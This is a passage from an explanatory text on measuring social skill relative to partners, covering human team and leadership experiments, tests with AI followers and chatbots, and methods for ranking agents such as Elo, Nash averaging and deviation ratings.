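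Some people seem to improve their group's performance by more than their individual skills predict. After adjustment for those skills, replacing an average member with one who is a standard deviation better as a team player raised the group's score by 0.13 standard deviations (*p* = 0.026), about 65% of the effect of a similar improvement in skill at the task itself. Without the adjustment, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations.

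Squaring these effects shows that one member's quality as a team player accounts for under 2% of the variance in a group's score on a task, and that member's total contribution for only about 6%. The rest comes from the other members, from how the three worked together, and from chance. The experiment can't separate the last two, because the researchers tried not to put the same people together twice.

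Whether the effect exists is also less certain than the main result suggests. When the researchers adjusted every task for all three individual skills, the effect fell to 0.11 and was significant only at the 10% level. Also correcting for errors in measuring those skills raised it to 0.16. The researchers gave 85 of the groups a fourth task, code-breaking, that they had not used to identify team players. Groups with better team players scored higher on it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.185).

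Team players had no higher IQ than others and didn't differ in agreeableness, conscientiousness or extraversion. They scored slightly higher on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, with a correlation of 0.16. The true relationship is probably stronger, since four groups give only a rough idea of how good a team player someone is. Even so, the photograph test couldn't replace the groups.

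Weidmann and Deming suspect that team players make their team-mates try harder, based on a result from the memory task. In most groups, each member memorised material that the other two never saw, so team-mates couldn't supply the answers. People still remembered more, by 0.09 standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in their team-mates' average score on the eyes test.

### Good judges need people they can read

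Some social skills only appear with certain partners, whereas a team player is supposed to help any team. Judging personality seems to be one of those skills. *Are first impressions really accurate?* (Jarrett, 2018) reports that psychologists have been looking for exceptionally good judges of personality for more than a century. By the 1950s they had begun to doubt that such people existed, partly because those who did well in one situation often did no better than others in the next.

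In *Reassessing the good judge of personality*, Rogers and Biesanz (2019) argued that earlier researchers had neglected the person being judged. Across four samples, thousands of students either talked to a stranger for three minutes or watched a three-minute video of one, then rated the stranger's personality. The researchers compared these ratings with the stranger's own description and with one from a friend or relative. They also calculated how accurately people judged each stranger on average, to find out who was easy to read.

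Some students were better judges of personality than others, but the difference was strongly evident only when they judged people who were easy to read. People who were hard to read gave few clues to their personality, so a good judge had little to notice.

Suppose a good judge's accuracy is 0.20 higher than an ordinary judge's with readable people, and no higher with others. If 20% of the people in a test are readable, the good judge's average lead is 0.04. If 80% are, it is 0.16. The judge's skill is the same in both tests, but the smaller lead in the first could easily go undetected. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* compares hard-to-read people to unsolvable exam items, and suggests that including them is one reason tests of judging skill tend to be unreliable.

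This dependence on partners is milder than the defector's, because the good judge in the example never does worse than an ordinary judge, whichever people they judge. A pair effect can mean that an agent's lead shrinks with some partners, as here, or that the agent does worse than others with those partners. The percentages from Kenny's model don't distinguish the two, so a tester has to look at the table itself.

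Good judges were slightly more accurate in conversation than when watching videos, which suggests that they also drew some clues out of people. But most of their skill lay in reading clues that were already there, so it was social knowledge more than performance. The students gained nothing by judging correctly.

### Autistic and non-autistic partners

The definition of autism includes difficulty with social communication. Some researchers suspect that much of this difficulty comes from the pairing of autistic and non-autistic people rather than from the autistic person alone. On this view, the two groups communicate differently, and each has trouble communicating with the other.

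Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 72 people. According to the International Neuropsychological Society's 2024 conference programme, a researcher told a story to one person, who told it to a second, and so on along a chain. Some chains had only autistic people, some had only non-autistic people, and some alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved the story as well as the non-autistic ones did, while the mixed chains lost more of it.

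In Kenny's model, this is almost purely a pair effect, because neither group was worse at passing on a story but each did worse with the other. If the result held up, it would be one of the best illustrations in people of the relative definition.

This finding has held up only in part. The University of Edinburgh's *Diversity in Social Intelligence Replication Project* reports that the same team repeated the study with more than 300 people at three universities. This time the mixed chains passed on the story about as well as the others. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) describes the two groups as communicating differently but equally successfully. The larger study deserves more trust on this point because the original study's 72 participants made up only a few chains of each kind, and one poor retelling affects everyone further along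 the chain.

The replication did find a pair effect on how people felt about each other. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports that rapport was lower in mixed pairs. Non-autistic people preferred interacting with other non-autistic people, and autistic people preferred learning from other autistic people. Rapport was higher when people knew whether their partner was autistic.

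Whether the pairing matters therefore depends on what counts as success. The larger study gives a reason to report separate scores for matched and mixed partners if success means that both people want to talk again, but not if it means how much of the story is passed on. In both studies, autistic people passed information to each other as well as non-autistic people did, which is hard to reconcile with a general communication deficit.

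These are group averages. Each person in a chain hears the story from one person and tells it to one other, so the method can't show whether a particular individual is good at either.

### AI agents as standard partners

Moving people between teams is expensive, and some still get better team-mates than others. Giving everyone identical artificial partners would remove this difference.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tried this with 249 people who acted as leaders. Each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three followers played by the language model GPT-4o. About half started with the human teams and half with the AI teams. The teams solved puzzles, such as identifying a strange fish, using clues that ruled out some of the five possible answers. Every member had some clues that nobody else had.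 The followers could write only to the leader, who had to collect the clues, decide which mattered, and assign each answer a probability.

With both AI and human followers, replacing an average leader with one who was a standard deviation better raised the team's result by about 0.65 standard deviations, so leaders accounted for about 42% of the variance. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems correctly, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Adjusted for leaders' individual skills, the effect was still about 0.52 standard deviations with AI followers and 0.46 with human ones, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Leadership Skills*.

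In the earlier experiment, a member's total contribution accounted for only about 6% of the variance. The two experiments differed in both their tasks and the roles they gave members. In the puzzles, all the information passed through the leader, who also gave the final answer, whereas the earlier groups had three members with similar roles. Because an environment can give one role most of the influence, the individual's share of the variation, like an individual's score, is not a fixed property of people.

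The researchers then checked whether the same leaders did well with both kinds of follower. The correlation between the two tests was 0.67. Chance variation in the scores makes this correlation lower than the one between the underlying skills, and correcting for it raised the figure to 0.81. A leader who is quick at puzzles will do well with any followers, so the researchers adjusted for individual skills, including skill at solving such puzzles alone. The correlation was then 0.52, or 0.69 after correcting for chance.

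These correlations are high enough for the AI test to be useful. It cost $23 per participant and ran by itself, while the human version cost $114 and required two researchers and a large group of people at the same time. But a corrected correlation of 0.69 still leaves about half the variance in leadership of people unexplained, and for anyone using the AI test to choose between individual applicants, the relevant correlation is the uncorrected 0.52.

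Some of what the AI test misses appears to be emotional. Each standard deviation of positive feeling that leaders expressed was associated with results 0.25 standard deviations better with human followers, but only 0.12 better with AI followers. Scores on a test of recognising emotions correlated at 0.45 with results in the human teams and 0.37 in the AI teams, although this gap could be chance. Some leaders also said the best human followers were better to work with because they filtered information and occasionally suggested better ways to solve the puzzles.

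In the prisoner's dilemma table, fixing the partner removes the partner effects, which make up 68% of the variation, from the comparison, but the tester can then no longer separate the individual effect from the pair effect. The reciprocator scores 0.67 more than the defector if everyone plays only with reciprocators, and 0.67 less if everyone plays only with cooperators. Both differences consist entirely of pair effects, because the two agents' individual effects are equal. Averaged over the three possible fixed partners, only a ninth of the variance between agents comes from individual effects.

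A test with a fixed partner therefore measures skill with that partner precisely, but its results may be misleading about skill with others. Weidmann and colleagues also ran their test with people, so they could tell how well the results carried over. They used one kind of puzzle, solved by typing, and say the link to success in real workplaces should be checked next. They also didn't try to make the AI followers as varied as human ones. Testing leaders with several kinds of AI follower, including reticent or confused ones, would show whether leaders who do well with one kind also do well with the others.

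### Ability alone and ability with an AI partner

Many people now work with an AI system as their actual partner rather than as a stand-in for a human one. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) asked whether working well with an AI system is a different ability from working well alone. They reanalysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with the help of a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

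Their method is item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Riedl and Weidmann modelled each person with two abilities, θ for working alone and κ (kappa) for working with the chatbot, and each question with two matching difficulties. This model was clearly better than a single-ability model at predicting answers that had not been used in fitting.

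The correlation between solo ability and ability with a chatbot was 0.34, so the people who did best alone did not always do best with the chatbot. But three questions are very few for measuring anyone's ability, and among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64. Solo ability would account for about 12% of the variance in ability with the chatbot by the first figure, and about 41% by the second. A separate skill could explain some of the remaining variance, but how much is still uncertain.

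The chatbots' effects were easier to measure. People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o raised this by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. (The 2025 version of Riedl and Weidmann's analysis put the gains at 29 and 23 points.) On their own, GPT-4o got 71% right and Llama 39%, but this 32-point gap shrank to about six when they worked with people. In Kenny's terms, their partner effects were much closer than their solo abilities, so an agent's performance alone isn't enough to judge how good a partner it will be.

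It is less clear that κ measures anything social. Riedl and Weidmann argue that it partly does, because it was related to theory of mind. They had language models rate how far each person's messages took account of what the chatbot knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with the chatbot. The ratings were more weakly associated with how well people did alone, and that association could have been due to chance. But the ratings come from the same messages that produced the chatbot's answers, so someone who simply writes clear instructions may get both a high rating and a good answer. The researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the messages, but they accept that they haven't shown that theory of mind causes the better results.

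They also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI system's advice but couldn't discuss it. These participants did worse than people working alone on every question the system got wrong. They also differed widely in how readily they followed the advice, and such differences make scores depend on the partner. In the chatbot study, someone who copied every answer would have scored 71% with GPT-4o, well above the average person working alone, and 39% with Llama, well below that average.

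Each person in the chatbot study worked with only one of the two models. The κ of someone who worked with GPT-4o therefore measures their ability with GPT-4o, which may include a pair effect as well as a more general skill with chatbots. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't examine which people suit which models. That would require each person to work with several models, as each leader did with several teams.

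### Stable over which partners?

These results could be evidence against the relative definition. If team players improve whatever group they join, and people who lead other people well usually lead GPT-4o well too, then social intelligence seems to be a property of the person.

The individual effect describes a person and can be stable for years, but it is an average over the partners in the study, so its value depends on who they were. Weidmann and Deming's team players showed their skill among fluent English speakers under 60, with a median age of 26, who had signed up for experiments at Harvard. We don't know how they would do with very different partners, such as a group of retired farmers. Kenny's correction doesn't help with this, because it estimates what would happen with more partners of the same kind.

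How much this matters depends on the pair effects. If they were all zero, one agent would lead another by the same amount with every partner. A tester would still need to specify a population to state a score, but the ranking would be the same in every population. The larger the pair effects are relative to the individual effects, the less reliably a ranking from one population applies to another. The relative definition therefore correctly requires a population for every score, but experiments are needed to find out how far a person's skill carries over to new partners.

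The leadership study is the most direct test of this so far, because the same people worked with two very different kinds of partner. Its corrected correlations of 0.81 and 0.69 suggest that much of the skill carries over. But participants in that study and the others either shared a goal or had no reason to cheat each other. Players in the prisoner's dilemma do have a reason to cheat, and in the example above, pair effects account for eight times as much of the variation as individual effects.

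## Turning results against many agents into a ranking

A tester who has tried many agents with many partners and opponents has a table of results and usually wants to know which agent is best. If the tester has chosen a population, they only need to average each agent's results using the population's weights and sort the scores. But in many contests the entrants play each other, so they become the population, and the ranking depends on who happened to enter.

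### Cycles

Sometimes every possible ranking places some agent above another that usually beats it. This happens when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes such a cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that relied on judging positions won 70% of its games against a version that relied on choosing promising moves. The move-choosing version won every game against a program called Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the position-judging version.

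A tester can still rank the agents by score, but the order will depend on the population. A outscores B against copies of B, while B outscores A against C. Either can therefore rank higher, and the same is true of every other pair in the cycle.

### Strict and partial grading

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo propose two measures of how often a test produces a consistent order. The tester takes three evaluated agents and puts two of them at a time into a pair of slots, keeping the same agents in the other slots. *Strict total grading* is 1 if the three can be ordered so that each agent gets a higher reward than any agent ranked below it when the two meet, and 0 otherwise. *Partial grading* also allows ties. The tester then averages the results over trios of agents, pairs of slots and line-ups of the other agents.

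A cycle scores 0 for both strict and partial grading, and a three-way tie scores 0 for strict and 1 for partial. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo mention football leagues in which two teams keep drawing with each other while a third regularly beats one and loses to the other. Those teams also score 0 for strict grading and 1 for partial.

In the predator-prey game, strict grading is at most 1/2 and partial grading is at least 1/2. The game has one prey and three predators, which makes 12 ordered pairs of slots. Six of these pairs contain two predators, who always tie because team-mates get the same reward. These six pairs contribute 0 to strict grading and 1 to partial grading whoever is playing, so only the six pairs that include the prey can show differences between agents.

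Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo treat the game's high partial grading as a strength, but at least half of it comes from the reward rule. A game with a single team would score a perfect 1 for partial grading without ranking any agent above another.

### The Elo rating

The usual way to rank players from wins and losses is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player *i* has a rating *r*ᵢ, and the predicted chance that *i* beats *j* is

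P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, often 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the player's predicted chance of winning. A player rated 1600 has a predicted 76% chance of beating one rated 1400. Winning adds about 8 points to the stronger player's rating, and losing subtracts about 24.

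Elo predicts every match from one number per player, which means that odds multiply. If A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C nine times as often as it loses. In a cycle, C usually beats A instead. For the three Go programs, Elo ratings picked the likelier winner in only one of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers to describe its place in a cycle, and the predictions then picked the likelier winner in all three. The extra numbers still don't put the programs in a single order, because each program usually loses to one of the others.

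Elo can also get win rates wrong when the order of the agents is clear. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings give A a 78% chance of beating C. Lanctot and colleagues find that this falls to 63% when there are ten copies of B, although A's actual win rate against C is still 90%.

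### A second copy of rock

Adding copies of an agent can also change a ranking. Suppose three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and each plays every other entrant equally often. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so all three average 0. If a second copy of rock enters, paper's average rises to 1/3 and scissors' falls to −1/3, while both rocks average 0.

| Entrant | Average with one rock | Average with two rocks | Elo rating with two rocks (rock = 0) |
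|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1/3 | 92 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1/3 | −92 |

Paper now beats two opponents and loses to one, while scissors does the reverse. No agent has changed, but paper is first and scissors last. The Elo column shows where the ratings settle after many games, with a draw counted as half a win. These ratings give paper a 74% chance of beating scissors, although scissors wins every time.

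A developer whose program beats rock could exploit this by entering more copies of rock. A company that enters several versions of one model can also skew the ranking by accident. A tester who recognises the copies can split one agent's weight between them, but near-copies are harder to spot, as with the *Overcooked* partners that turned out to behave almost identically.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a method that handles copies automatically. They imagine a game in which two people each choose an agent from the table, and the two agents then play each other. In a *Nash equilibrium* of this game, each person chooses, possibly at random, in such a way that neither can gain by changing only their own choice. In rock, paper, scissors, each person chooses each agent a third of the time. An agent's *Nash average* is its average result, with each opponent weighted by its equilibrium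 probability.

With two rocks, several equilibria exist, and the method uses the one with the most even weights. Each rock gets a weight of 1/6, and paper and scissors keep 1/3 each. Paper's average is then 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0, and the other agents also average 0, as they did without the copy. Adding weak agents doesn't distort the result either. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and each other agent's Nash average is its result against that agent.

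Nash averaging is a weighted average over opponents, like the score in the 2014 definition, but its weights come from the results rather than from the tester. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a user may have good reason to disagree with those weights. For example, a shop with mostly easy-going customers has little use for a score based on the customers an adversary would send.

The method also produces many ties, because all agents with positive weight in the equilibrium get the same Nash average. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight learning programs and 54 Atari games, treating the games as opponents. Four programs tied for first place, and only four games had any weight. When the researchers added the scores of a human and of a program that moved at random, the human replaced one of the four leaders. Four games again had all the weight, but only one was from the original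 four.

Small changes in the results can also cause large changes in the ranking. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by a margin that is gradually reduced. All three tie as long as C keeps any advantage over A. Once A is slightly ahead of C, A gets all the weight, and B drops from joint first to a clear last, with a score equivalent to winning 18% of its games. Near that point, a few lucky games could decide whether B ties for first or comes last.

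### Alpha-rank and voting

Alpha-rank, another method based on game theory, models a process in which agents keep replacing one another. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's alpha-rank rating as the share of this process it occupies in the long run. In a simplified version, a randomly drawn entrant challenges the current agent and takes its place if it wins. Rock, paper and scissors then get a third each. Adding a copy of rock again helps paper, which gets 2/5 while scissors and each rock get 1/5, because scissors is now replaced twice as quickly as the others.

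Lanctot and colleagues instead borrow methods from elections. Each game or task acts as a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Voting doesn't require a common scale, so a tester can combine euros earned in one game with goals scored in another, and can still decide how much each task counts. But a ranking ignores margins, so winning by one token counts as much as winning by ten.

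They favour a rule called *maximal lotteries*, which gives each agent a probability of being the winner. An agent that beats each of the others on most tasks gets a probability of 1. In a cycle, several agents share the probability. Adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the other agents' probabilities. To get a full ranking, they remove the winners and repeat the calculation with the rest, which sorts the agents into tiers and keeps those in a cycle together.

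They also tested how well different ranking rules predict results in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and shifting alliances. Their data covered 31,049 games played by 52,958 people. They ranked the players using about 90% of the games and compared the rankings with the results of the rest. Three of the five voting rules they tested made significantly fewer errors than Elo, which has to treat each game as 21 separate two-player matches. Borda, a voting rule that awards points for each finishing place, did significantly worse than Elo.

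### Copies in games with more players or shared interests

Nash averaging works only for two players with opposed interests. Marris and colleagues developed *deviation ratings*, which work for any number of players and any mix of shared and opposed interests. They are the first ratings this general that don't change when copies of an agent are added.

Their method looks for a joint plan, which gives a probability to each possible line-up of agents, such that no player can gain on average by ignoring the plan and always using the same agent. An agent's rating is the average gain a player would get by always using it instead of following the plan, so it is zero or negative. Many plans usually meet this condition, so the method chooses one that makes the highest rating as low as possible. It fixes the ratings of the agents that keep this value from going lower, then repeats the procedure for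 the rest.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with cooperators, reciprocators and defectors, the resulting plan is for both players to use reciprocators half the time and both to use defectors the other half. Each player earns 1/3 when both use reciprocators and −1/3 when both use defectors, for an average of 0. A player who always used a reciprocator instead would also average 0, while one who always used a cooperator or a defector would average −1/3. These averages are the ratings, so the reciprocator ranks first and the other two tie. Adding a thousand more cooperators would not change the plan or the ratings.

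In a population of 60% cooperators, however, the defector's actual score is 0.47 and the reciprocator's is 0.20. The choice between the two methods depends on why cooperators are so common. A tester should count them all if 60% of the people an agent will meet really are cooperators, but should ignore the copies if cooperators make up 60% of the entrants only because someone submitted many copies.

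This matters even more when agents need to coordinate. On the narrow path, two walkers get 1 each for keeping to the same side and −1 each otherwise. Suppose three agents always keep left and one always keeps right. When each agent meets every other, a left-keeper averages 1/3 and the right-keeper averages −1. Deviation ratings would rank all four equally because neither side is better in itself, but an agent that keeps left will do better in a town where most people keep left.

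### Ranking language models

Marris and colleagues also applied their method to language models, using LiveBench results from August 2024 on 18 tasks. They set up a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task that separates the two models. Four models tied for first, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each was particularly good at a different task. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the tie shows that such a rating can put several models first when none is best at everything.

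In LiveBench, each model works alone. Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, compares two models' replies to the same request, but the models don't interact there either. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo, which Chatbot Arena uses, has no built-in way to account for the task. Marris and colleagues add that anyone could raise a model's rating by repeatedly submitting requests it handles well.

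SocialGym's models play one another, and their Elo ratings changed with the game and the role. A tester could calculate deviation ratings from the same kind of results, treating each role as a separate player. This would keep copied models from distorting the ratings, but the ratings would still combine skills that SocialGym found to be quite different.

### Cooperation and credit within a team

Win-loss ratings don't work for cooperation. In a cooking game where two players share every point, they always tie, so Elo would give a good cook and a bad one the same rating if it compared only their rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, as with SocialGym's scoring, a win-loss rating ranks a defector first even among reciprocators, although it earns less in total than they do. For both games, the tester should compare how much agents earn with the same partners rather than who finishes ahead.

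A tester who wants to rate team members individually has to decide how much of the team's result to credit to each. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give every member the full team reward. They mention but don't use the *Shapley value*, which is the average amount a member adds over every order in which the team could assemble.

Suppose one cook earns 60 points an hour alone, another earns 20, and together they earn 120. The stronger cook adds 60 when arriving first and 100 when arriving second, for an average of 80. The weaker cook adds 20 when arriving first and 60 when arriving second, for an average of 40. The two averages add up to the 120 points the cooks earn together.

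Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing what every smaller team would have earned. A five-a-side team has 31 possible groups of players, and the tester may learn little about the full team from a match with only two of them on the pitch. The tester could fill the empty places with stand-ins, but a better stand-in would reduce everyone's measured contribution. The Shapley value also divides the credit within one particular team, so it doesn't show how a player would do in another.

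To compare individuals, it is usually better to move agents between teams and estimate each agent's individual effect with Kenny's model. If agents can't change teams, the tester should rank the teams instead.

### One number, a profile or the worst case

A tester can report an agent's results as a weighted average, as a profile that lists the result with each type of partner, or as the result with the worst partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each method gives a different ranking.

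| Report | Ranking of the three agents | Effect of a second copy of a partner | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Depends on the population | Changes the score if every entrant has equal weight | Choosing an agent for a known mixture of partners |
| Profile by partner type | Reciprocator above cooperator, defector not comparable with either | None, if the tester puts the copies in one type | Finding weaknesses, or letting users apply their own weights |
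| Worst case | Reciprocator and defector tie, cooperator last | None | Dealing with unknown or hostile partners |

A single number is the right choice when someone has to pick one agent and knows whom it will meet, as in the furniture marketplace with 80% human buyers and 20% automated ones. The same number would be misleading for a marketplace with the opposite proportions.

A profile lets both marketplaces use the same test results. It often gives only a partial ranking, because one agent is clearly above another only if it does at least as well with every type of partner. The tester also has to decide what the types are. Treating patient and impatient buyers as one type could hide that an agent does well with one and badly with the other.

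An agent's worst-case score is most useful when partners can seek out its weaknesses, as swindlers do. But some partners hold every agent to a low score. No agent can average more than −1/3 against a defector, so a low worst-case score may show only that the test included one. The tester can allow for this by also reporting the best result any agent achieved with the same partner.

Worst-case scores are also sensitive to chance, since the lowest of many uncertain results is likely to be low partly by bad luck. Suppose an agent's true average is 0 with every partner, and each measured average has a typical error of 0.2. The lowest result will be about −0.11 on average with two partners and about −0.31 with ten. Testers should therefore give every agent the same number of partners and episodes, then retest the lowest-scoring pairing before reporting its score.
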